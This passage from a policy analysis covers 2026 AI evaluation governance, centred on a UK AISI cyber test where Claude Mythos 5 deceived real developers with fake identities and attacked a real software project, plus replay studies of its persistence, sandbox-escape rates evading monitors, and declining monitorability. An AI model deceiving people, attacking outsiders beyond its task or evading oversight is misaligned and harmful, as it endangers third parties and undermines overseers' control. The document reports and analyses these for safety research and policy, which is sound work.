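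Anthropic replayed the worst run many times without real internet access, and Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports the results. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started from early points in the run. This fell to 13% when the researchers edited its earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. But once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, or 5% when edits showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggested that the model had built up "momentum".

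The institute's experiment started just before the model submitted its malicious code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe editing the summary of earlier work that the model relied on to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it attacked in every sample when left to continue its task, even with all 16 edits. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples when the researchers also added a section instructing it not to.

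These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's drop from 83% to 13%, perhaps mainly because the interventions came at different points. Anthropic intervened before the model had committed to the attack, while the institute intervened when the attack was nearly ready. If so, a warning is far more useful at the start of a task than halfway through, and testers cannot assume that a model that gives the right answer about an attack will refrain from it.

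Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never seen a model deceive real people in this way. But Anthropic thought the model had overstepped its task somewhat less than in the malicious-package case, because the model tried permitted methods first and the institute's error made them "very difficult, if not impossible". That is a fair point about the worst run, but it does not excuse the runs in which the instructions were correct.

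The two organisations disagreed more clearly about newer models. Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal Anthropic model began the attack in 0% to 13% of Anthropic's replays, and Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped. The institute was unsure, because newer Anthropic models also wrote more often that they might be in a test. Its caution seems justified, because Opus 5.5 was the only one of seven models in its experiment that did not frequently attack after recognising the harm, and its reasoning also showed more awareness of being tested than earlier models' did.

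The industry also cannot count on newer models to behave better. In simulated tests before GPT-6 Astra's public release, the institute found that the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

### Who was responsible for the British case

The institute chose the settings, and it had allowed internet access so that models could download tools. It admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. It had also received several warnings. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists an April post about an agent inside a sandbox that worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. It also lists a post from 21 July that reported cheating in all of the institute's cyber evaluations. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident the same day, four days before the trouble at the institute began.

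The institute already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it could probably have limited access here too. It was therefore mainly responsible for letting the models reach outsiders. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies".

Anthropic supplied the model and let the institute switch off its filters. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and Anthropic had trained it. Anthropic had described milder biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier system cards, but it acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Government testers exist partly to find such faults, so a bad result is not in itself a reason to blame the developer. But Anthropic had reason to discuss the known faults with any tester who planned to connect the model to the internet. Neither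 Anthropic nor the institute has said whether they did.

In the worst run, the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, up to three days after the first unauthorised action. Nobody was watching the run with tools designed to catch such behaviour. Staff began reviewing the run within minutes of the alert, and stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

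Anthropic said the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the more restricted counterpart of Mythos 5, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. The institute had switched them off to see what the model could do. Filters that alerted staff without blocking the model might have allowed this while still flagging the behaviour, and either Anthropic or the institute could have proposed them before the test.

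The institute notified GitHub before publishing its report, worked with the company to inform users whom the model had contacted, and removed what the agent had left behind. It also contacted other affected parties. It did not publish the dates of these notices, but the report came out seven days after the alert.

That compares well with some of Anthropic's cases. The company notified the outsiders affected by its four incidents but did not discover the January incident until August. In another test, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny.

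No published agreement between UK AISI and Anthropic specifies who must watch a run, how soon outsiders must hear about an attack, or who pays for damage. The Record reported that the summer's disclosures raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. The unpublished American framework reportedly has no process for telling the public about incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, but a failed attack during a foreign government's test would probably not count as one.

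The gap mattered less because the attack failed. If the project had accepted the malicious code, a business that installed it could have suffered losses without knowing whether to seek compensation from the institute, Anthropic or both. The organisation running a test is usually best placed to warn people because it has the full record. It also makes sense for that organisation to pay for damage caused by its settings, and for the developer to share the cost if it failed to disclose a known fault. But testers and developers would have to agree on this before a test, and they would need insurance or public money to cover the compensation.

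### What changed

UK AISI no longer gives its cyber ranges internet access by default, and staff must now justify using it. The institute also began building finer network controls, monitoring that can flag or block an action during a run, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. According to Anthropic, the institute has committed to running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the institute had scanned about 40,000 records of past evaluations for similar behaviour by early August.

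For its September tests of GPT-6 Astra, the institute used other AI models to simulate the whole setting, so no action could reach a real person. This is much safer, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their October study because it recognised the simulation too often. A model that has identified its targets as simulated may also attack them more freely than real ones. The institute is working on more realistic simulations.

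Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. It then asked every organisation that tests them with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run tests in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and check the configuration every time.
- Have the model look for ways out of the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision.
- Confirm that the task is solvable.
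- State in the instructions what the model may and may not do.
- Monitor each run continuously, and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

Outside tests have since resumed on these terms. The practices are sensible, and most would have helped in the British case. A company now sets safety conditions for the people who examine its models, which is reasonable as long as it doesn't use them to avoid a difficult test. The list covers preventing and detecting incidents but does not require anyone to notify or compensate affected outsiders.

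Anthropic also added live monitors to its internal tests, and these reliably caught the behaviour from its own incidents. But a separate monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

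These measures leave out some users of the same kind of model. UK AISI reassured the public that the versions it had tested were not commercially available, but iTnews pointed out that the Glasswing partners also use Mythos 5 without these classifiers. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing safety practices for those partners. They do not normally ask the model to attack a network, so the risk is probably lower, but their work is outside a test institute's controls.

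METR is to review both sets of incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic covers the four cases in the company's own tests, runs for an initial eight weeks, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. UK AISI is giving METR the records of the British case.

Anthropic also used the incidents to argue for slower development. Some of its senior leaders and many employees signed a letter calling for more coordination on this, and the company said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible. It distinguished this from its own decisions to pause or delay work, which it could make alone. An industry-wide mechanism would need governments and rival companies to take part, and a way for each to check that the others were complying.

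## April to November 2026: a weakened US centre and what companies ask of Congress

Governments would need a capable American tester to verify any slowdown, but the American centre, CAISI, had no settled leader for much of 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run it, then replaced him within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still being onboarded when the department picked Chris Fall, a science official from Trump's first term. Transformer reported that the White House had removed Burns four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic.

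Fall resigned in July after three months. A department official then said his appointment had been interim from the start, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). The department had not mentioned this in April, when it called him "the next Director". Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

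The centre still had respected specialists, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. But they had little say in the government's biggest decisions about AI models. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's new models days before the June export order, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what the models could do. Transformer found little sign that this work affected the order.

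### The publishing halt

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented Trump's voluntary review order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. CAISI could still test models and share the results within the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

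The halt was not complete, as NIST released a report on 17 July on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had launched in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software.

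The report also gives results for American models. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models turn known browser flaws into attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI ran the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so the developers were evidently still cooperating. But these scores were published only for comparison, the companies had already announced the models, and CAISI did not publish a full assessment of any of them.

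In late November, the GLM-5.2 report was still the assessment featured on the centre's page, according to NIST. The halt therefore seems to apply mainly to American models, although the government has not published its terms. The public can read about a Chinese model's weaknesses in detail, but has to rely on Anthropic and OpenAI to learn what CAISI found in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. The administration can more easily approve a report that shows American models in the lead than one that embarrasses an American company.

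### Closer to the White House

In autumn the centre was renamed CAISSI, a name that includes "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Its listed duties stayed largely the same, and the more important change was in who supervised its staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on 12 October that three senior officials from the centre would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. On 8 November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) carried an Associated Press story in which two former officials described the arrangement as informal.

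Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think that staff closer to the president will have more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official defended the move by citing poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

The critics can point to the publishing halt, which Cairncross helped to order. But the centre was losing its independence before October. According to Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the job. The old arrangement had therefore given it little protection or influence. The supporters' case is also plausible, because FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Kratsios has told lawmakers the centre would benefit from more resources. If the White House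 lets the centre publish full assessments of American models again, the critics' fears will look less justified.

The centre's access to the White House could make it more useful to developers, because its testers might be able to correct a technical mistake before it led to another export order. It could also make companies more cautious about disclosing weaknesses, because what they report to the centre's engineers could now reach the officials who asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

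### How much money the centre has

Published figures for the centre's budget differ mainly because of a loan. The Associated Press gave $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer gave about $15 million and put the British budget at almost six times that. Its figure includes the same $10 million from Congress plus half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The $10 million figure is the better guide to the centre's regular income, because the loan covers only two years.

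UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. OpenAI's release documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The companies may not have disclosed everything CAISI told them, so this is imperfect evidence of the quality of its work. Still, a team with a much smaller budget will probably find fewer problems in the same week.

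### Four designs for federal testing

Lawmakers and Anthropic have proposed very different ways to put testing on a legal footing:

| Proposal | Who tests | Who pays | Who can block a release | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | The centre, mainly through voluntary agreements | Taxpayers, up to $20 million a year | Nobody | No override reported |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Private auditors licensed by the centre's director | Developers hire the auditors; up to $100 million a year in public money for the centre | The auditors cannot, and companies need not follow their advice | Overrides many for three years |
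| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Developers | The commerce secretary, in an emergency | Overrides rules for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Anthropic's October draft | Outside evaluators, who need no licence | Not reported | The government, if it convinces a court | Overrides some; Anthropic is rewriting this part |

The AI Security and Innovation Act would change the least. It would make the centre permanent, as the companies asked in their 2024 letter to Congress, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and order a study of moving it out of NIST. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the bill's $20 million for the centre "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, according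 to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). According to Transformer, a House rule kept the bill at $20 million. That sum is a limit, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had published a draft of the much broader Great American AI Act in early June. The main change for companies, described in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), is that large developers would have to hire "independent verification organizations" to check their compliance and safety plans. The centre would license these private auditors and receive reports of serious incidents. This would make it more like a regulator, though private firms would do much of the checking.

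Industry critics attacked the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Most Democrats thought it overrode too many state laws. The sponsors began to pursue parts of the draft as separate bills.

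### What the FRONTIER Act would do

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced one of those bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and sets stricter duties for larger companies. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it followed that framework.

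Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety measures were good enough. The verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine models the company used only internally. It would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. That would address a weakness in the 2025 arrangements, under which companies controlled most of what the public learned, although a company could still redact the public version of each report.

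A verifier paid by a developer has a reason to be lenient. The bill addresses this through conflict-of-interest rules and by requiring the government to revoke the licence of a verifier that wrongly approves a model's safety. But it also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so they would risk little beyond their licence. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers could have up to a year to hire a verifier once the first suitable one was licensed. The first assessments might therefore begin about 18 months after the bill became law, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

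The bill would not require a government test before release. A new under secretary for AI security at the Commerce Department would license the verifiers, and the bill gives the existing centre no role.

However, the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. An initial order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. The company could request a hearing at the department but could not challenge the order in court on ordinary grounds until the secretary made it final. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it.

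No other official, including the president, could use any other means to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would give developers some of the legal certainty they lacked in June, but it might not have stopped the export order against Anthropic. Lutnick based that order on the threat from foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could do the same.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which helped organise the 2024 letter, said the bill was better than the earlier draft but needed "critical changes" (ARI, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). The same week, other House members proposed a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

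### Anthropic's draft and the objections to it

In June Anthropic (2026) published a framework for a federal law. The law would cover companies that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would exempt small startups but cover many more companies than the handful that would need a licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act.

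The bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress was weaker in other ways. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates objected that the draft would give the government less control than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic admitted that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

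The advocates were right about the evaluators, because without licences the government would have less control over who could check a developer, and a company could more easily choose a friendly or inexperienced firm. The objection to involving a court is less convincing. After the June export order, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge to see the evidence first, and courts can act within hours in an emergency. But officials would have to explain a complex technical danger to a judge quickly, and a mistake could do serious harm if the danger was real.

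The October draft is consistent with Anthropic's call in June for a legal process to block unsafe releases, but it makes blocking a model about as hard as possible without removing the power to do so.

### Whether companies want a weak tester

OpenAI has asked for more money for CAISI, and in early June, about a week before news of the publishing halt, it publicly called on policymakers to strengthen the centre. It also prefers federal testing to separate state systems. That preference became clearer in September, when Massachusetts considered a bill that would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months. OpenAI and Google opposed the requirement, while Anthropic and safety groups supported it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, citing The Information.

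In 2025 Google had asked for federal law to override state rules, so it may have been opposing a state requirement rather than independent evaluation itself. Microsoft had supported joint research with the centre in May, but Microsoft, Meta and xAI are not known to have endorsed any of these federal proposals.

A sceptic could reasonably conclude that companies support funding for a government tester as long as it cannot block their releases. OpenAI's position fits this fairly well, since it wants a better-funded centre but opposed one of the few proposals that would have made outside evaluation compulsory. The bills that companies supported in 2024 would not have let the centre block a release.

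But a company that wanted weak testing would have little reason to ask for a larger budget. With more staff, the centre could find more faults, which could help persuade officials to impose an emergency order or Congress to pass stricter laws. The British institute has no power over releases, yet its larger team has found weaknesses that companies went on to fix, so funding can improve safety even without that power.

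Companies also have a selfish reason to want a competent tester. In June, the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and other officials with little technical expertise helped decide whether Anthropic could sell its models. A respected centre might have shown them that other models could find the same flaws as Anthropic's.

The charge is therefore too simple, because OpenAI and Google seem to want a federal tester that is capable but has little power over them. The charge fits Anthropic less well. Anthropic supported compulsory evaluation in Massachusetts and accepts that the government should sometimes be able to block a model, but its October draft suggests it wants that power to be hard to use.

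### After the November elections

None of the four proposals had become law by the end of November. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Neither that bill nor the AI Security and Innovation Act is known to have reached a full House vote. In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar came close to proposing their own bill on advanced AI, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026). Neither outlet's headline gives Anthropic's objections.

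Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Bills not passed by then expire, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, but Trump can still veto its bills.

Republican support will therefore matter. On 19 November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, launched a caucus on AI safety and innovation to promote legislation and bring developers, independent experts and officials together after incidents (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The caucus has no testing bill of its own yet.

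## September to December 2026: Britain loses early access to one Claude model and tests the next

UK AISI can test an unreleased model only with the developer's consent, which Anthropic apparently did not give for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released the model on 1 September 2026, and about a week later the Financial Times reported that the institute had not received it beforehand. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after the institute had tested it.

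Like its predecessor, the model came in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 went on general release the same day, while Mythos 5.1, which had fewer safeguards, was for approved organisations.

### What is confirmed

| Claim | Who stands behind it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations at first | Anthropic | Confirmed |
| UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release | The Cabinet Office and the institute | Confirmed |
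| UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release | The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter | Reported, and the government did not dispute it |
| Comparable American organisations did get it | The Financial Times | Reported |
| Anthropic was falling into line with the Trump administration | British officials, according to the Financial Times | Unconfirmed suspicion |

*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations". The company added that it was working with the US government to give more partners access, in the US and abroad. It did not publicly explain why it had left out the British institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* includes the Cabinet Office's full statement, in which a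 spokesperson said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic, and cited the Astra test as evidence that it was still examining the most advanced models.

This was the first time in recent years that the institute had not tested a major model, or at least a major Anthropic model, before launch. News reports called it simply the first time, but in April 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had not yet let the institute test anything before release.

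Lack of time does not explain the exclusion. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 and its visible reasoning for 10 business days before the launch, longer than UK AISI had with either Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. Private firms also tested Fable 5.1's safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that one of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to get working cyberattacks out of the model and succeeded only when a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps.

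The institute had particular reason to examine Mythos 5.1 but did not get early access to it. eWeek reported that in Anthropic's own simulations, the model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 wrote a full working exploit in 98% of attempts. Anthropic also found it unusually good at controlling what it put in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks, and took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. UK AISI had been tracking that problem in its pre-release tests since May.

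### Washington, or the aftermath of July

The suspicion of American influence has some basis. When Anthropic regained Mythos 5 in June, it said it was coordinating with the US government before offering the model to international partners. Britain had already asked for an exemption from the export limits on Anthropic's models, and the Trump administration had refused, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

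But coordinating with Washington over customers is different from being ordered to exclude a government tester. eWeek noted that Mythos 5 had also been restricted to selected American organisations, yet UK AISI was allowed to test it. American officials may not have needed to ask for anything this time. A dispute with the Commerce Department had left Anthropic without its main product for more than two weeks in June, so the company had good reason to be cautious about sending an even stronger model abroad.

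The July incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project from the institute's test systems, suggests a less political explanation. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the summer's incidents. UK AISI also stopped its highest-risk cyber tests, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced only on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its work. Mythos 5.1 came out during this pause.

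Anthropic has not said that the pause was its reason, and the pause would explain only part of the decision. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra during the same period by simulating the whole setting. It could have done the same with Mythos 5.1, or studied the model's knowledge of biology, since that work requires no internet access. The public evidence does not show whether Anthropic was worried about Washington, the institute's security, or both.

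### How people interpreted the exclusion

British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American AI companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a related fear in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models. But OpenAI had let the institute test its most powerful model that same week, which was evidence against these fears.

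Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a London policy organisation, said the exclusion was "just the start of what is to come". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", The Next Web reported.

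Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more concerned about safety than about Britain's influence. He called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more capacity than the US centre. If only the US centre sees a model, the smaller team does the testing and nobody checks its results. Ed Newton-Rex, who thought the institute "has no teeth", wanted governments to make independent testing compulsory.

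Preston Byrne, a lawyer, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech and suggested that the country might get American software earlier if it censored less. That explanation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's cooperation, because OpenAI was subject to the same British rules.

The narrowest interpretation was that Anthropic's decision applied to only one model. The Next Web suggested testing this by seeing whether the institute received the company's next frontier model before its release.

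### The institute gets Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. On 2 December, AISI published results from a pre-release version in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

The exact date when UK AISI regained early access is not known. METR (2026) recorded its observations of an early version of the next model on 23 September, so Anthropic was sharing that model with some outsiders within about three weeks of releasing Mythos 5.1. UK AISI reopened most of its testing around 1 October and must have had the model before 9 November, so the interruption lasted ten weeks at most. Anthropic and the institute still cooperated during the interruption, exchanging findings on the July incident for their joint publication in October.

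The institute had fairly deep access. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that it tested a version of the model with the safeguards switched off. Its staff also found that the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one test, so they almost certainly had some view of its written reasoning. The published accounts do not establish how many days they had or whether they saw the model's internal workings.

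In one experiment, the institute asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about one in six of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

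The post also covered other companies' models. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student in school competitions an estimated 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. A model that can do this much without writing anything down gives a monitor less to read. The newest model in the study appears only under the code name DERWENT, and the institute did not name its developer. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concluded that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

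These results make the earlier exclusion look more harmful. Mythos 5.1 came between two models that the institute did test, and Anthropic had already noticed early signs of the same problem in it. The company and other governments could have learned of the problem sooner from an outside measurement in August.

The return of access supports the idea of a single decision and counts against a general protectionist turn, at least for now. It does not rule out American influence. Anthropic had recently expanded the programmes through which organisations apply for Mythos, and it may have resolved the question of foreign access with Washington in the meantime. McBride's prediction was about the next two years, so one release cannot refute it. Newton-Rex's criticism still applies, because Anthropic chose to give the institute Mythos 5.2, just as it had chosen to withhold Mythos 5.1. Brundage's concern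 about precedent also still applies, because other developers have now seen that a company can skip the British test and face about a week of bad publicity.

### What the American partnership could not provide

In theory, Britain might have learned about Mythos 5.1 from the US centre, but the announced terms of the two governments' 2024 memorandum of understanding don't require either side to hand over an unreleased model. Governments normally use such memorandums to record what they intend, and neither could expect a court to enforce this one.

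The partnership has always depended on the companies. In 2024 the British institute could share its results on a Claude model with the Americans because Anthropic was willing to let it. In September 2026 the British institute would have had to get the information from the US centre, which officials had told to stop publishing its assessments. The centre's staff may have shared some information privately.

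If a company refuses early access, UK AISI can still test the public product after launch. For example, it can look for ways around Fable 5.1's safeguards and report them to Anthropic. But it cannot reliably measure what the underlying model could do for an attacker who got past those safeguards. Customers also already have the product by the time UK AISI finds a weakness. Ministers can complain in public, but the Cabinet Office chose not to.

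They also have some commercial influence. On 9 September Teresa Carlson, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, spoke at a cybersecurity conference with the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. FedScoop (2026) reported her saying that the company wanted the "five eye community" to be able to use all its tools. The Five Eyes are the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A company that hopes to sell to the British government has a reason to keep the government's testers happy, but this gives Britain influence only if it is willing to buy from someone else.

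If Washington refuses, Britain has fewer options. It can ask for an exemption, as it did without success in June, but neither a British law nor a European one would help against an American export ban.

### Whether Britain should make testing compulsory

Before the exclusion, ministers defended the voluntary system. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July that UK AISI already received recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He accepted that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The early access was a good argument for waiting to legislate, but less than two months later Anthropic had apparently withheld a model.

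The government had promised in January 2025 to establish the institute in law. Such a law could protect the institute's existence and budget without giving it any right to see a model, so it would not necessarily answer Newton-Rex. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, as Business Quarter noted in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

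A duty to submit models for testing would be hard to draft. A law that required a test only before a developer offered a model in Britain would have missed Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered at launch only to organisations in the United States. To reach it, Parliament would have to cover the underlying model, so that the general release of Fable 5.1 gave UK AISI the right to examine the same model without its safeguards. eWeek raised a similar question about agents, since testers could examine a model alone or with the tools, passwords and network access that customers give it. Testing a model with that access is more realistic but also more dangerous, as events in July showed.

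A broad duty could also lead companies to launch later in Britain, which is a much smaller market than the EU. A narrow law could instead require a developer to give the institute a set number of days with each new frontier model, and leave the decision to launch with the company. That would have prevented the loss of early access in September and meant little extra work for a company that already cooperates, although an American export ban would still override it.

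The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a more drastic measure, a private member's bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI and due before Parliament on 8 September. Under the bill, nobody in Britain could lawfully build superintelligent AI, and ministers would have to keep watch over systems that might lead to it and limit them. Private members' bills rarely pass without the government's support, and a British ban would not apply to models that companies build in California.

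The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has prioritised international agreement. In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September, he committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The AI Security Institute plans to help by working with companies to develop best practice, and this might later inform formal technical standards.

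On 30 November Burnham went further and called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject. He indicated that international principles should come before a British bill.

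The promise of independent checks matters most to UK AISI, and its value depends on who does the checking. Given their earlier proposals, Google and OpenAI could probably both support a compact in which the US centre checks American models for everyone. That would leave Britain relying on the arrangement that gave it no right to see Mythos 5.1.

Burnham would also need the support of the Trump administration, which has told its own testing centre to oppose foreign rules that it considers excessive. Such a negotiation can end as it did with the Bletchley statement of 2023, in which leaders recognised the importance of testing but did not require companies to accept it. If the government keeps putting the compact first, UK AISI will probably have to negotiate access to the models of 2027 one at a time.

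## Late 2026: who tests what before a release

Each developer arranges its own outside tests, so the testers and their access differ from one model to the next. System cards are the best public record of these tests, although developers write them and decide most of what goes in. The table covers two major releases of autumn 2026. It draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), METR's summary of its work on Claude Mythos 5.2, and UK AISI's account of the same model.

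| Model | Outside tester | Risk area | Time | Access | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Unauthorised attacks, sabotage, ease of monitoring | "Limited"; days not stated | Included raw written reasoning | Attacked outsiders in some simulations; did not sabotage safety research |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Three days | Near-final version, with written reasoning on two of the days | Little misbehaviour, but the model often suspected a test |
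| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Biology | Not stated | Several versions, including one that did not refuse biology requests | Highest scores SecureBio had seen on two virology tests |
| GPT-6 Astra | Irregular | Cyberattacks | Not stated | Not stated | Solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges; GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 |
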